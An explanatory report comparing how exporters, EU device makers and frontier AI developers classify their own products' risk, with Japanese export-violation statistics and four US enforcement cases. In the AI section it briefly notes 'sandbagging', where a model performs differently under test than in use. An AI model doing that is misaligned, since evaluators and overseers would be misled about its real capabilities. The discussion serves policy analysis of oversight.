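# What Export Control Self-Classification Errors Suggest About Developers Rating Their Own AI Risk

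## How exporters, device makers and AI developers classify their own products

Self-classification means that a firm decides, without prior approval, which legal or risk category its product belongs to. An American exporter decides whether a camera is on the list of goods that need an export licence. A European manufacturer decides whether a medical device carries so little risk that it can go on sale without an outside check. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have similarly decided whether each new model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computers on its own.

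In all three fields, a high category can mean licences, outside assessors, delay or expensive safeguards, so firms have a reason to prefer a low one, which mostly lets them go ahead. The firm also knows its product better than anyone else does, which is a large part of why governments leave the first judgement to it. Exporters and device makers have classified their own products for decades, and frontier AI developers for about three years, so the record of the older fields is a reasonable place to look for what goes wrong.

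### Exports: one thermal camera

Dual-use items are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Governments keep control lists of the items that need an export licence for some destinations. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS offers exporters, such as a firm that wants to sell a thermal camera abroad, three ways to find the right ECCN.

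The firm can ask the manufacturer how the camera is classified. A manufacturer that has exported the camera before has probably classified it already, though BIS advises the exporter to check the answer because the codes change over time. Asking saves work, but the manufacturer is still classifying its own product, and every reseller who trusts a wrong answer repeats the error.

The firm can also classify the camera itself. *Decision Tree Tools for Self-Classification*, a guide from Florida International University's compliance office, starts with the US Munitions List, a separate list for military items that takes precedence. If the camera is not there, the firm turns to the Commerce list, which has ten categories and five product groups, and compares the camera's technical parameters with the likely entries. For many thermal cameras, the classification depends on the frame rate, the number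 of images per second. Guidance from the Department of Energy puts long-wave infrared video cameras that run faster than 9 hertz under 6A003, and those that run at 9 hertz or slower under 6A993. The slower cameras can be exported without a licence to every country except six that the guidance lists as supporters of terrorism. Licence requirements can also depend on the buyer. Until a 2024 rule change, BIS required a licence to send even a 9 hertz camera to a military user anywhere but Canada.

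Products that fall under the Commerce rules but match no entry on the control list go into a residual category, EAR99. Most commercial products end up there, and most of them need no licence unless the destination is under embargo or the buyer or use is prohibited. An exporter reaches EAR99 by searching the list and finding no match, and FIU points out that there is no list of EAR99 items to check the result against. An "EAR99" on the form looks the same whether the exporter searched the list carefully or never opened it. FIU also calls the regulations "ambiguous, internally inconsistent" and tells its researchers not to classify anything without the export control office.

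The remaining option is to ask BIS for a ruling. BIS still asks the firm to recommend a classification first, or to explain which ambiguity prevented it from doing so. BIS then issues a classification with a tracking number. Nobody may cite this ruling as evidence that the item falls under the Commerce rules, so an exporter who skipped the munitions list cannot use it to show that the item isn't on that list.

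### Medical devices: four classes and a declaration

The European Union has no agency that approves medical devices before sale; the European Medicines Agency regulates only drugs. Manufacturers themselves declare that their devices meet the law and put the CE mark on them, as *Medical Device Apps* (Keutzer and Simonsson, 2020) explains. A device's risk class determines how much outside checking is required before that declaration.

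| Class | Risk | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | None for most devices |
| IIa | Low to medium | Notified body |
| IIb | Medium to high | Notified body |
| III | High | Notified body; an expert panel also examines the clinical evidence for certain devices |

A notified body is an organisation that national authorities designate to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses one with the right expertise and pays it. For the higher classes, the notified body inspects the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation and issues the certificates that the manufacturer needs before it may declare conformity. A Class I manufacturer also has to compile technical documentation, but ordinarily no outsider reads it before the device goes on sale. The rationale is that a fault in a low-risk product should do little damage, so paying an assessor and waiting months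 would add little safety. Three kinds of Class I device do need a notified body: sterile devices, devices with a measuring function and reusable surgical instruments.

A device's class depends largely on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer states. That purpose also determines whether the product is a medical device at all. Two apps with the same code can therefore fall under different rules because their makers claim different things for them. Software also has its own classification rule, which moved many apps out of Class I. A manufacturer that wrongly picks Class I does not go through the notified body review that might have caught the mistake.

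### Frontier AI: a threshold and a committee

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its strongest models for severe risks and how it responds to those risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common subjects.

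The thresholds are mostly written descriptions rather than numbers. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The next level, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Neither capability can be measured directly, as a camera's frame rate can.

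AI developers use tests as evidence when they rate their own models' risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three common kinds. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model supplies a particular skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices carry out a stand-in for a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much more often the first group succeeds. In the simplest sequence, the developer starts with the comparison, which takes the least effort, and runs the simulation only if earlier tests don't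 settle the question, though practice is messier. If the comparison wrongly suggests that a model is safe, the developer may never run the better test.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the score on each test that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or a laboratory study by an outside party. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, so test scores inform the rating but don't determine it. The group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process.

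Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who then share it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has committed to outside review of its risk reports in two situations. The first is when the Trust asks for it. The second is when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge that conclusion. This second trigger has the same weakness as Class I, because the outside check depends on the company having already given itself the higher rating.

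A higher rating places more obligations on the developer. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against the relevant harm in place before release, along with tighter security. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and the 2025 text commits it to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026, for a model named Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm designation on 1 September, after the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic has committed itself to less. Its policy separates what the company plans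 to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company declines to promise the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

The developer also writes the thresholds, and this is the largest difference from the older fields. An exporter applies a list that BIS wrote, and a device maker applies classes that the EU wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the categories they apply, and they can revise them: in August 2026, between the two Astra announcements, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework. Law has begun to close in around the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds in it and comply with it, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document that sets its practices against that law and the EU's code of practice. But the California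 text, as METR quotes it, concerns thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and leaves the developer to choose them. (Some laws also sort models by the amount of computing that went into their training, which is at least something one can count.)

### Ways to be wrong

A classification can fail in four ways that are worth keeping apart, because different remedies suit them.

- Honest error: an exporter copies the frame rate from an outdated data sheet and files a 30 hertz camera under 6A993.
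- Omitted classification: a firm ships the same camera as ordinary electronics and never checks the control list.
- Strategic under-classification: a manufacturer knows that doctors will choose treatments by its app, and argues for Class I anyway because a notified body would be slow and expensive.
- Over-classification: a developer holds back a model as dangerous when it could not in fact have helped a novice at all.

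The first three usually lead to under-classification, which puts a product in a less controlled category than the rules require. Over-classification gets less attention because it breaks no rule and mostly hurts the firm and its customers. Some developers knowingly accept it by using precautionary ratings, which treat a model as past a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. These developers will sometimes rate a model as riskier than it is.

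A firm can also put a product in the right category and then ignore the duties that come with it. If the exporter correctly classifies the camera under 6A003 but ships it without the required licence, the exporter has broken the law, and more guidance on reading the control list would not have helped. Enforcement statistics tend to mix these cases with misclassification.

Designing a product to sit just below a limit is also not an error. According to the Department of Energy, many manufacturers sell the same camera model in a fast and a slow version. The slow version runs at 9 hertz or less, so it belongs in the lower category. The concern is that it could be sped up later, and in 2009 BIS added a licence requirement for software that raises a camera's frame rate. AI models can also become more capable after they are tested, even if nobody designed them to stay below a limit. Better tools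 and prompting methods can draw more out of a model after release than its testers did, which is why OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### The missing denominator

The error rate is the number of wrong classifications divided by the total number of classifications, but data on the total are nearly always missing. Regulators mostly publish the violations they detect, so the published count depends on how many classifications firms make, what share are wrong, and how likely a wrong one is to be detected. Multiplying these three figures gives the expected count. If firms make 10,000 classifications and the regulator reports 50 errors, the error rate is 0.5 percent if the regulator catches every error and 5 percent if it catches one in ten. A rising count may mean that firms have become more careless or that regulators are inspecting more.

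A breakdown of violations by cause does not show what share of classifications are wrong. Misclassification could account for half of all known violations even if only a small share of classifications were wrong. Inspections overstate the error rate when officials pick products that already look suspicious, because those products are misclassified more often than products in the market as a whole. A random sample would avoid this bias.

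Counting the errors, the top of the fraction, is also difficult because somebody other than the firm needs to know the right answer. A camera's frame rate is easy to check because a laboratory can measure it, and a back-check, a second independent measurement, will almost certainly agree. Checking is harder when the answer depends on a manufacturer's stated purpose or on whether a part counts as "specially designed" for a controlled item, and two competent lawyers may well disagree.

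This is harder still for AI capability. A strong test result can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a weak one may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI also plans for "sandbagging", where a model performs differently under test than in use. When Anthropic determined in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, it added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with four outside research organisations. Their announced subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the pilot does not clearly provide a second opinion on the capability rating itself.

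Few of the available cases can yield a true error rate, and it matters which ones rest on a proper sample and an independent judgment of the correct classification. The questions for each case are how often and why firms put their own products in the wrong category, and who discovers the errors.

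## Japan's published causes of export violations

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) publishes a breakdown, by main cause, of the export violations it closes each year. It also publishes who discovered them and whether the exporter had a compliance programme. The figures help explain why firms misclassify and who finds out, but they are much less useful for estimating how often they do.

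Japanese exporters classify their own products, much as American exporters do. According to METI's *Recent Trends in Security Trade Control* (2025), if a product meets the specifications on the control list, the exporter needs a licence for every destination, even to ship it to its own factory abroad.

### Mostly, nobody checked

METI's *Analysis of Foreign Exchange Act Violations* (外為法違反事案の分析結果について, 2025) covers cases closed in fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025). Classification failures were the main cause of 52 percent of them. In 32 percent of all cases, the exporter had not determined whether the item was controlled or had assumed that it was not. In 15 percent, the exporter had made a determination but got it wrong or misread the law, and in 5 percent it had accepted another firm's wrong determination.

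Weak management caused another 36 percent. This group includes firms that had no export control rules, did not know the law applied to them, or had rules but mostly did not put them into practice. Misused exemptions and licences made up 10 percent. METI attributed 2 percent to intent.

Four earlier editions, for fiscal 2019 (2020), fiscal 2021 (2022), fiscal 2022 (2024) and fiscal 2023 (2024), use nearly the same categories.

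| Fiscal year | No determination | Wrong determination | Another firm's error | All classification | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19% | 10% | 12% | 41% | 1% |
| 2021 | 33% | 11% | 7% | 51% | 11% |
| 2022 | 32% | 16% | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| 2023 | 21% | 30% | 18% | 70% | 3% |
| 2024 | 32% | 15% | 5% | 52% | 2% |

METI withholds the number of cases, but most of the counts can be worked out from the percentages it gives for small groups of firms, because only certain fractions round to those values. The fiscal 2024 figures fit a total of 80 cases. The same method gives 55 cases for fiscal 2021, 50 for 2022 and 33 for 2023. With so few cases, some of the movement in the table is probably noise. In fiscal 2023, the only year in which wrong determinations outnumbered missing ones, there were ten wrong determinations and seven missing ones.

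The published cases for the four years from 2021 total 218. In about 67, the exporter had made no determination, in 36 it had made a wrong one, and in 22 it had relied on another firm's error. Among the violations that came to light, failing to make a determination was therefore nearly twice as common as making a wrong one.

The real share of omissions is probably higher, because a firm that doesn't know it is exporting has no reason to check the control list. METI attributes a separate 9 percent of the fiscal 2024 cases to ignorance of the law, and gives the example of a firm that sent a listed product abroad as a sample without realising that a sample counts as an export.

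The products help explain why so many firms never check whether what they sell is controlled. Valves, pumps, mass spectrometers and frequency changers were among the items that came up most often in fiscal 2024. They are on the control list because some versions are useful for making chemical or nuclear weapons, a use that may not occur to someone selling valves to an ordinary factory.

### METI's own examples

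In one case, a firm had been exporting a product that it had correctly classified as uncontrolled. When the manufacturer discontinued the product, the firm shipped a replacement with a different model number. The replacement performed about as well, and the firm assumed that it was also uncontrolled, but it was controlled. METI comments that exporters must classify at every export, because a compatible part may have improved specifications. The firm's assumption was a reasonable guess about the product, but control status often depends on a single parameter, and a replacement that a catalogue lists as equivalent may differ in that parameter.

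Another exporter classified its product correctly, but a later change in the law made the product controlled. The firm did not notice and kept shipping it without a licence. Even firms with a system for tracking changes can be slow. METI's inspection results for fiscal 2019 (2020) describe a company whose export control office circulated news of a January list revision. The business division did not read it carefully and decided to update its classification table only in July, so the table contained errors for more than half a year.

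A third firm relied on a certificate from the manufacturer, which had misclassified the product. Japanese law still holds the exporter responsible. METI's inspectors therefore tell firms to obtain the item-by-item comparison behind a manufacturer's certificate and check it themselves. In fiscal 2023 the inspectors also criticised the use of classification forms with the result already filled in.

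In one case of misjudgement in the narrow sense, an exporter had to check its product against two headings of the list but checked only one, and concluded that the product was uncontrolled. METI does not name the product, but numerically controlled machine tools, for example, appear under both headings. A more careful reader or a better-designed form might have caught the error. Firms can also ask METI before exporting, but the Japan Foreign Trade Council (2025), a traders' association, complained that the replies mostly just refer to the law, and that detailed questions begin only once the firm files an application.

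### Who found the violations

Customs officers uncovered 59 percent of the fiscal 2024 cases by checking shipments after export. Exporters found 30 percent themselves, other firms pointed out 7 percent, and METI found 4 percent. In fiscal 2021, customs found 20 percent and exporters found 38 percent.

The case counts suggest that customs is finding more violations, not that Japanese firms have become worse at catching their own mistakes. Exporters found about 21 violations themselves in fiscal 2021 and about 24 in fiscal 2024, while the number that customs found rose from 11 to 47. Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, the total rose by 47 cases, and customs accounted for 33 of the increase.

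METI does not explain the increase. Fiscal 2021 was a pandemic year, when METI (2022) carried out its own inspections by video link, and customs officers may also have visited fewer firms. Customs had already found 40 percent in fiscal 2019, so the 20 percent looks more like a low point than a normal baseline. The published figures don't show whether more exporters broke the rules in fiscal 2024 or customs looked harder.

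Customs can also detect violations involving goods more easily than those involving technology. Officers can compare goods with a declaration at the border, but controlled technology may leave the country when a foreign subsidiary opens a file on a shared server. METI gives this as an example of a violation that the firm did not recognise as an export. Technology made up 16 percent of the fiscal 2024 cases, but its share of undetected violations could well be larger.

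### Firms with a compliance programme

About 1,200 Japanese firms have registered compliance programmes with METI. These are internal rules for classification, checks on buyers, shipping, training and audits. Firms need such a programme to get most kinds of bulk licence, which cover many shipments at once.

Firms with a programme are much more likely to discover their own violations. In fiscal 2024 they found 61 percent themselves (14 of about 23 cases), while firms without a programme found 17 percent (10 of about 57). Customs found 74 percent of the violations at firms without a programme. The gap appears in all five editions. It was narrowest in fiscal 2023, when firms with a programme found 46 percent themselves and the others found 18 percent.

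METI takes this as evidence of how much internal audits matter. That is plausible, since a firm that never reviews its old shipments will rarely find an error in them. But firms with a programme also have more to gain from reporting what they find. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export control information, reported in *Relaxing the Operation of Export Controls* (安全保障輸出管理の制度運用緩和, 2013) that METI used to ask nearly every violator for five years of export records and a progress report a year later. From about autumn 2011, METI began to accept a simple report from firms that had discovered a violation through their own programme, provided it had done little harm. A firm without a programme could find the same error and keep quiet because it expected a heavier investigation. The violation would then enter METI's figures only if customs found it.

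The two groups probably differ in other ways too. Firms that want bulk licences tend to export often, and they may have specialist staff whether or not they have a registered programme. So the comparison supports the view that programmes help firms find errors, but it does not show how much of the gap the programmes cause.

It is even harder to tell whether the programmes prevent errors, because METI does not publish programme firms' share of Japan's controlled exports. These firms committed 29 percent of the known violations in fiscal 2024, but without their share of exports, we can't judge whether that is a good record. Classification errors caused 61 percent of the violations at programme firms and 49 percent at other firms. Programme firms are not necessarily worse at classification, since they had fewer failures of basic management, which makes classification errors a larger share of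 their violations.

### Do inspections work?

METI also inspects exporters, mainly firms with a registered programme, whether or not it suspects a violation. The firm first fills in a checklist about its own controls, and inspectors then question staff and look at documents. METI's *Results of Compliance Inspections* (外為法法令遵守立入検査の結果について, 2025) covers 86 firms in fiscal 2024. Nine received a serious finding, meaning a legal violation, a false statement or a programme the firm was not following at all. Another 58 were asked to improve something, so 78 percent of the firms had findings.

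Only 24 of the 218 formal findings concerned classification, so at most 24 of the 86 firms had a classification finding. The 78 percent figure therefore does not mean that 78 percent of exporters misclassify their products. Many of the examples concern poor records or unchecked certificates, and in those cases the product may have been classified correctly.

METI also compares firms by whether it had inspected them before. Seven of the eight firms inspected for the first time had findings (88 percent), compared with 60 of the 78 inspected before (77 percent). METI concludes that inspections are effective in getting firms to build and maintain proper controls.

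Eight firms are too few to support that conclusion. If one of the seven firms with findings had passed, the first-time rate would have been 6 of 8, or 75 percent, and the experienced firms would have looked slightly worse. Even if inspections made no difference and every firm had a 77 percent chance of a finding, at least seven of eight firms would have findings about 42 percent of the time.

More years help. The results for fiscal 2022 (2024) and fiscal 2023 (2024) allow the same comparison.

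| Fiscal year | First inspection: firms with findings | Repeat inspection: firms with findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 of 9 | 22 of 45 |
| 2023 | 25 of 27 | 54 of 73 |
| 2024 | 7 of 8 | 60 of 78 |
| Total | 39 of 44 (89%) | 136 of 196 (69%) |

Chance would seldom produce a gap of almost 20 points in samples of this size, but the firms in the first-time group were mostly small. In that group, 33 of the 44 firms had 300 or fewer employees, compared with 57 of the 196 in the repeat group. Among small firms, 88 percent had findings at a first inspection and 81 percent at a later one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap is wider among larger firms, but only 11 of those were being inspected for the first time.

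The rate for repeat firms also rose from 49 percent to 77 percent in two years. Experienced exporters are unlikely to have deteriorated that quickly, so METI may have inspected different kinds of firm or applied a stricter standard. Such changes are larger than the effect METI wants to measure. A much better test would be to inspect randomly chosen firms and later compare them with firms that were not inspected, as experiments on other kinds of audit have done.

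### Errors nobody counted, and intent nobody proved

None of this gives an error rate for Japanese exporters. Customs cleared 21.87 million exports in 2020, according to METI's annual report chapter on trade control. Dividing 80 violations by a number of that size gives about four per million, but that is the rate at which METI closes cases. Most of those exports presumably involved items unlike anything on the control list, one wrong classification can affect hundreds of shipments, and nobody has checked a random sample for unnoticed errors. Over-classification hardly appears among the violations because it breaks no rule.

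The correct classification is itself sometimes in dispute. The machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki sued the state over a criminal investigation into its exports, and the Tokyo High Court's judgment became final in June 2025. CISTEC (2025) reports that the police and prosecutors then reviewed what had gone wrong and stressed working more closely with METI on interpreting the rules. If investigators can have trouble interpreting the control list, some of the exporter misreadings that METI records may have been defensible readings that METI did not share.

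The figures for intent deserve the most caution. METI closed 69 percent of the fiscal 2024 cases with only a report on the cause and a promise to prevent a recurrence. Much of what it knows about motive must therefore come from violators, who would much rather admit to carelessness than to cheating. METI does not explain what evidence it needs to record a case as intentional.

In one of METI's examples, an employee knew that an export required procedures under the law. The delivery date was close, so the employee classified the product as uncontrolled without asking a superior and shipped it. METI correctly treats this as a failure to set up a proper management system, but it also comes close to strategic under-classification, because the employee had a reason to want the lower category and chose it under pressure.

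METI attributed 11 percent of violations in fiscal 2021 to intent, or about six cases. All six were at firms without a compliance programme, and four were at firms with 20 employees or fewer. Very small exporters may cheat more often. It may also be easier to prove intent against a firm with no paperwork than against one that can produce a signed, reasoned classification form for a product it wanted to ship.

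## Four US export cases, from honest mistake to self-serving reading

American settlements cover fewer violations than METI's figures but describe them in much more detail. When BIS settles a case, it publishes a charging letter that describes what the firm sold, how the firm had classified it and sometimes what its employees wrote to each other at the time. That is enough detail to ask whether a firm misread the rules or picked the reading that suited it. One can't really tell from METI's figures, which attribute 2 percent of fiscal 2024 cases to intent.

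Four settlements, two from 2021 and two from 2026, range roughly from mistake to strategy. They give the regulator's account, and no judge tested the allegations. FLIR Systems, Teledyne FLIR and Applied Materials admitted the conduct, but firms make such admissions to close a case. FLIR Systems also agreed not to dispute the allegations in public, so its silence since then is little evidence for or against them.

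### Photonics: lasers shipped as EAR99

In December 2014 Photonics Industries, a laser manufacturer in New York State, shipped 25 picosecond lasers to China in three consignments and tried to ship eight more. (These lasers emit pulses that last trillionths of a second.) The firm had classified them itself as EAR99, the residual category, and stated in its paperwork that they needed no licence. According to BIS's *Charging Letter* (2021), they belonged under 6A005, which BIS controls for national security reasons, and needed a licence for China. BIS did not give the lasers' value in the letter, explain how it had discovered the shipments or mention any self-disclosure. Photonics paid $350,000.

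The classification itself looks like an ordinary error. The law firm Baker Botts points out in *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS* that the control list contains thousands of items and that exporters often have to compare several entries before choosing one. BIS was noncommittal, writing that Photonics had "purportedly mistakenly" classified the lasers.

The shipping papers are harder to explain. Photonics told its freight forwarder to declare Hong Kong as the final destination, although it knew the lasers were going to Shenzhen in mainland China. It said the customer had asked for this. If Photonics believed the lasers were EAR99, it had little reason to hide China from the American authorities, because most EAR99 products can go there without a licence. Perhaps the customer had its own reasons, or perhaps someone at Photonics suspected that openly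 declaring a shipment to China would attract questions. BIS did not choose between these explanations, and charged Photonics only with exporting, and trying to export, without a licence.

Photonics never asked BIS for a ruling on the lasers, although the option was publicly known. When another laser exporter, Marysol Technologies, paid $180,000 to settle a similar case, BIS (2008) advised companies that classify their own products to consult a licensing officer. But a ruling is optional, and a firm that feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to request one, so not asking is weak evidence of bad faith.

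The last charge suggests carelessness. In May 2016 Photonics sold a laser to Sichuan University, which was on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. This laser was correctly classified as EAR99, but the university's listing meant it still needed a licence. Photonics already knew that BIS was investigating its 2014 shipments, yet it still had no procedure for checking customers against the list, a gap that a firm carefully gaming the rules would probably have fixed first.

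### Teledyne FLIR: how much of the camera is American?

FLIR makes thermal cameras. Teledyne Technologies bought it in May 2021, and in February 2026 the business, now called Teledyne FLIR, paid $1 million over 19 violations. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, nine of these were exports to China in 2017 and 2018 of cameras FLIR had made in Sweden with American parts. FLIR had given the American camera kits the right ECCN, 6A003, but misjudged whether US export rules covered the finished cameras at all.

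For exports to China, the rules generally cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. The exporter works out the share itself:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product

Suppose a Swedish camera is worth $4,000 and contains an American camera kit worth $1,200. The American share is 30 percent, so the camera needs a licence. If the firm counts only the infrared sensor inside the kit, worth perhaps $800, the share falls to 20 percent and the camera appears outside the US rules.

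FLIR made this mistake with its kits, and a similar one with its camera cores, which combine a sensor and electronics in a housing. It left the lens out of a core's value even when it shipped the two together, because a lens on its own would be EAR99. According to BIS, FLIR should have valued the whole product as it left the United States. The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Fines Thermal Camera Exporter $1 Million for China Export Violations* attributes the kit error to an assumption that only the controlled component counted, which is a natural misreading of a rule about "controlled" content.

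The history also suggests a mistake. FLIR had used the method since at least 2013, and for whole product families, so it had not invented it to make a particular sale possible. The firm found the problem in 2018 while reviewing the classification of some of its cameras, and reported it to BIS. It is awkward for FLIR, however, that it had exported the kits from the United States as cameras and then valued them as if they were only sensors.

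A quite different charge in the same settlement concerns the Zenmuse XT2, a drone camera made in Europe around an American FLIR camera. FLIR was working on it with a Chinese drone manufacturer in 2018. On the previous model, the drone maker had paid FLIR a share of the profit on each unit. This time the two companies negotiated a "market collaboration fee". BIS alleges that they designed the fee partly to raise the finished camera's price until the American content fell below 25 percent of that price. In the example above, raising the price from $4,000 to $5,000 would lower the $1,200 kit's share to 24 percent without any change to the product.

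BIS charged the fee as evasion, but charged the kit and lens errors only as causing unlicensed exports. One company made all of these calculations, in the same period and under the same rule. The charges differed because the company had different reasons for arriving at its numbers. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warns exporters that BIS can treat any attempt to "engineer" a price below the limit as evasion.

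The remaining nine charges do not involve misclassification. FLIR's Shanghai affiliate failed to keep the records its licence required of demonstrations of a $1,000 camera. In 2024 the company also sent eight shipments of correctly classified cameras to a Hong Kong address that BIS had recently put on the Entity List. Teledyne had asked its software vendor whether the screening system would catch such addresses, and the vendor had said it was working on the problem. An employee first noticed an alert in February 2025, eight months after the rule took effect, and Teledyne then reported the shipments.

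Crowell & Moring reports that the company disclosed all 19 violations, but BIS mentions disclosures only for the nine Swedish exports and the eight Hong Kong shipments, so the company may not have disclosed the fee voluntarily. BIS did not publish the total value of the trade.

### FLIR Systems: a sensor and a missing lock

FLIR had already settled another case in April 2021, shortly before Teledyne bought it. FLIR paid $307,922 for misleading the officials who were deciding how to classify a new product.

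The product was an uncooled focal plane array, an infrared sensor used in thermal cameras. The US government had generally treated such sensors as military items. In April 2013 FLIR requested a ruling that would move its sensor from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items. Officials worried that buyers might put the sensor into weapon sights. According to BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), FLIR responded with two sets of misleading statements.

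FLIR told officials that an encrypted "handshake" locked the sensor to FLIR's own camera electronics, making it "effectively useless" on its own. In October 2013, BIS asked the company to verify this, and a senior compliance representative confirmed it. But FLIR never got the lock to work and went on to produce cameras without it.

The other set concerned the market. FLIR told officials that it had designed the sensor specifically for smartphones, with a "commercial-only focus", but its internal presentations listed several other products, and it was planning to supply cameras for small reconnaissance drones. In September 2013, while officials were still considering the request, FLIR took a pre-production camera to a defence trade show in London, where it worked with a Norwegian defence customer. After the ruling, that customer made the first purchase, for use in drones.

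The officials placed the sensor under 6A002 in December 2013. FLIR disclosed the inaccuracies several years later. In December 2018 the government upheld the classification despite "continued concerns" about what FLIR had told it, so FLIR's offence was in how it had argued for the classification, not in the classification itself.

FLIR asked for a ruling, as BIS recommends, but officials could classify only the sensor FLIR described. Asking for a ruling is therefore good evidence of honesty only if the firm also discloses the facts that might count against it.

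The evidence of intent is stronger here than in the other three cases, at least on the second charge. BIS alleges that FLIR described a product for smartphones while knowing the sensor would go into other products. On the lock, BIS alleges "incomplete or inaccurate" statements, but not that the compliance representative knew the answer was false. FLIR's engineers may have expected to finish the feature. BIS called the violation "egregious" when it announced the settlement.

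FLIR had other export problems. Mondaq's *FLIR Enters Into Consent Agreement With DDTC* describes a State Department case in which FLIR reported that about 1,350 foreign employees had access to controlled military data. But that suggests weak internal controls at least as much as bad intentions.

### Applied Materials: a detour through South Korea

Applied Materials, an American company, makes ion implanters, machines that chipmakers use to change the electrical properties of silicon. It built most of the equipment for them in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to customers, including SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The equipment came under ECCN 3B991, and until September 2020 the company could ship it to SMIC without a licence. The dispute was over whether US rules still applied to the equipment after a stop in South Korea, not over the ECCN.

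On 25 September 2020 BIS informed Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a licence to send this equipment to SMIC, because of the risk of military use. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to every item under US export rules. Applied Materials applied for licences. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, it also pressed ahead with what it called a "dual-build" process:

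1. SMIC placed an order, and the Gloucester plant built part of the equipment.
2. Applied Materials sent the unfinished equipment to its South Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete it.
3. Workers in South Korea finished the assembly and tested the result.
4. The subsidiary shipped the equipment to SMIC without a licence.

The company's trade compliance group reasoned that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign-made product. It relied heavily on the number of hours worked there. Substantial transformation is a legal test from customs law, and BIS points out that the phrase appears nowhere in the export rules. BIS concluded that the equipment was still American, because production had begun in the United States and virtually all the parts had come from there. One type of module was stored in South Korea without being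 modified.

BIS counted 56 shipments and attempted shipments, worth $126,250,150. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay twice that, $252,500,300, which BIS described as the most the law allows. According to Supply Chain Dive, it was the second-largest penalty in the agency's history, after Seagate Technology's $300 million. BIS mentioned no self-disclosure and did not explain what first drew its attention.

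Much of the evidence suggests that Applied Materials acted strategically. The company had begun discussing the Korean process in spring 2020, when it expected restrictions on customers such as SMIC. The day after the BIS letter arrived, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. The compliance group had just warned senior executives that the company could not export or reexport certain American items to SMIC. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block whenever a shipment passed their substantial transformation checklist.

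Applied Materials also had a lot to lose. Selling ion implanters to SMIC brought in between $112 million and $150 million a year, and the company estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021, while the licence applications were still pending, a manager wrote that SMIC had several competitors "knocking on their door". The company used the new process only for SMIC and kept shipping implanters to every other customer from Gloucester.

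The company had many chances to ask BIS whether the theory was sound. It had filed more than 1,100 licence applications with the agency, some of them for the same equipment and the same customer, but BIS describes no attempt to ask.

BIS nevertheless attributed the violations to a "misunderstanding" and did not charge evasion, although it did so two weeks later over FLIR's pricing. Law firms have gone further. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) refers to "evidence of active evasion", and Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* describes the Korean process as a way to avoid US licensing. BIS wrote only that the company had set up the process to keep selling to one listed customer, which implies a motive but doesn't settle whether anyone knew the theory was wrong.

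Some evidence favours the company. It wrote its theory into a checklist and kept applying to BIS for licences to ship directly, which seems unlikely if it was committing deliberate fraud. Arnold & Porter describes the settlement as a formal rejection of the theory, so BIS may not have rejected it so plainly before. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also closed their investigations without action, though prosecutors drop cases for many reasons.

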